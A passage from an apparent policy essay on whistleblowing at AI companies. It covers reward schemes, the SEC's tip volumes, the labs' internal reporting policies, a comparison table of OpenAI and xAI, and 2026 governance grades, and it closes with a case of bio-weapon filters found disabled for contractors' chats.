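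Better evidence comes from Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales's 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Across all industries, employees exposed about 17%, well below the 40% of fraud that Ganz and Koch credit to whistleblower protections. Their figure also cannot show how many people would have reported without those protections.

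If rewards are a share of fines, someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would earn nothing. SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation, and a 30% share of that, $300,000, would not cover the $400,000 expected loss of the researcher with $2 million in shares. Ganz and Koch want penalties for retaliation to depend on a company's revenue. If fines for safety violations did too, a fine of 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be $17 million, and a 10% share would be $1.7 million. The proposed federal Act includes no rewards.

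Rewards also attract weak claims. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. Many of the other tips may have been honest or even correct, but critics say that a team of only 30 to 50 people had to read them all, which is roughly 10 to 16 tips per person every week. An AI office would receive far fewer, but each might take an expert days to assess.

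Payments can also draw people away from internal channels. The US Justice Department rewards only information it does not already have. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, warns that employees may therefore report to the department without telling their employer first. This may not matter much for fraud, but the pump company could stop a dangerous pump the same afternoon if told about it, while an investigation might take years.

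### The labs' own channels

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Transformer reported late in 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish one. Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, credited Google with becoming more open about its policy. AIWI, a nonprofit campaigning for companies to publish these policies, received a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign from another company, which it did not name.

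In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and xAI described their own policies:

| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No |
| Who oversees reports? | The board or its audit committee, the legal or compliance department, and human resources | Human resources |
| Can an investigation start without management's approval? | Yes | No |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes | No |
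| Whom does it protect from retaliation? | Current employees and contractors | Current employees |
| Is there a deadline for replying? | No | No |

OpenAI's written policy was clearly stronger than xAI's, though xAI may have changed its policy since SB 53 began requiring large developers to offer an anonymous channel. The lack of response deadlines matters because people who hear nothing are likely to assume that nothing is happening. The EU's whistleblower directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months.

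The involvement of OpenAI's legal department is harder to judge. Lawyers know how to run an investigation and protect evidence, but their client is the company. They may also be able to keep their findings out of court, and Debevoise mentions stronger claims to legal privilege as a reason to hire outside lawyers. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the reporting channel, independently of both executives and the legal team. That would be an improvement, though directors may also own shares or owe their seats to the chief executive.

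The most recent ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Three of the four indicators behind this grade concern whistleblowing: how open the company's policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

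The reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable written policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. OpenAI was graded before it dismissed three safety researchers in October, and the reviewers would presumably want to examine those dismissals under the third indicator.

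Figures on how staff use reporting channels would be more informative than the policies. Karl Koch of AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they respond. A low number can mean that staff are afraid to report, so a lab would also need to ask them in confidence what they had noticed but not reported.

A hotline helps only when someone has noticed a problem. Anthropic received the best governance grade of the nine companies, yet its filters against biological weapons were off for contractors' chats for almost a year before it found out. If nobody knew the filters were off, a better hotline would not have shortened that time. A routine test that sent a forbidden request through every route into the model, including the contractors', could have revealed the gap on the first day.
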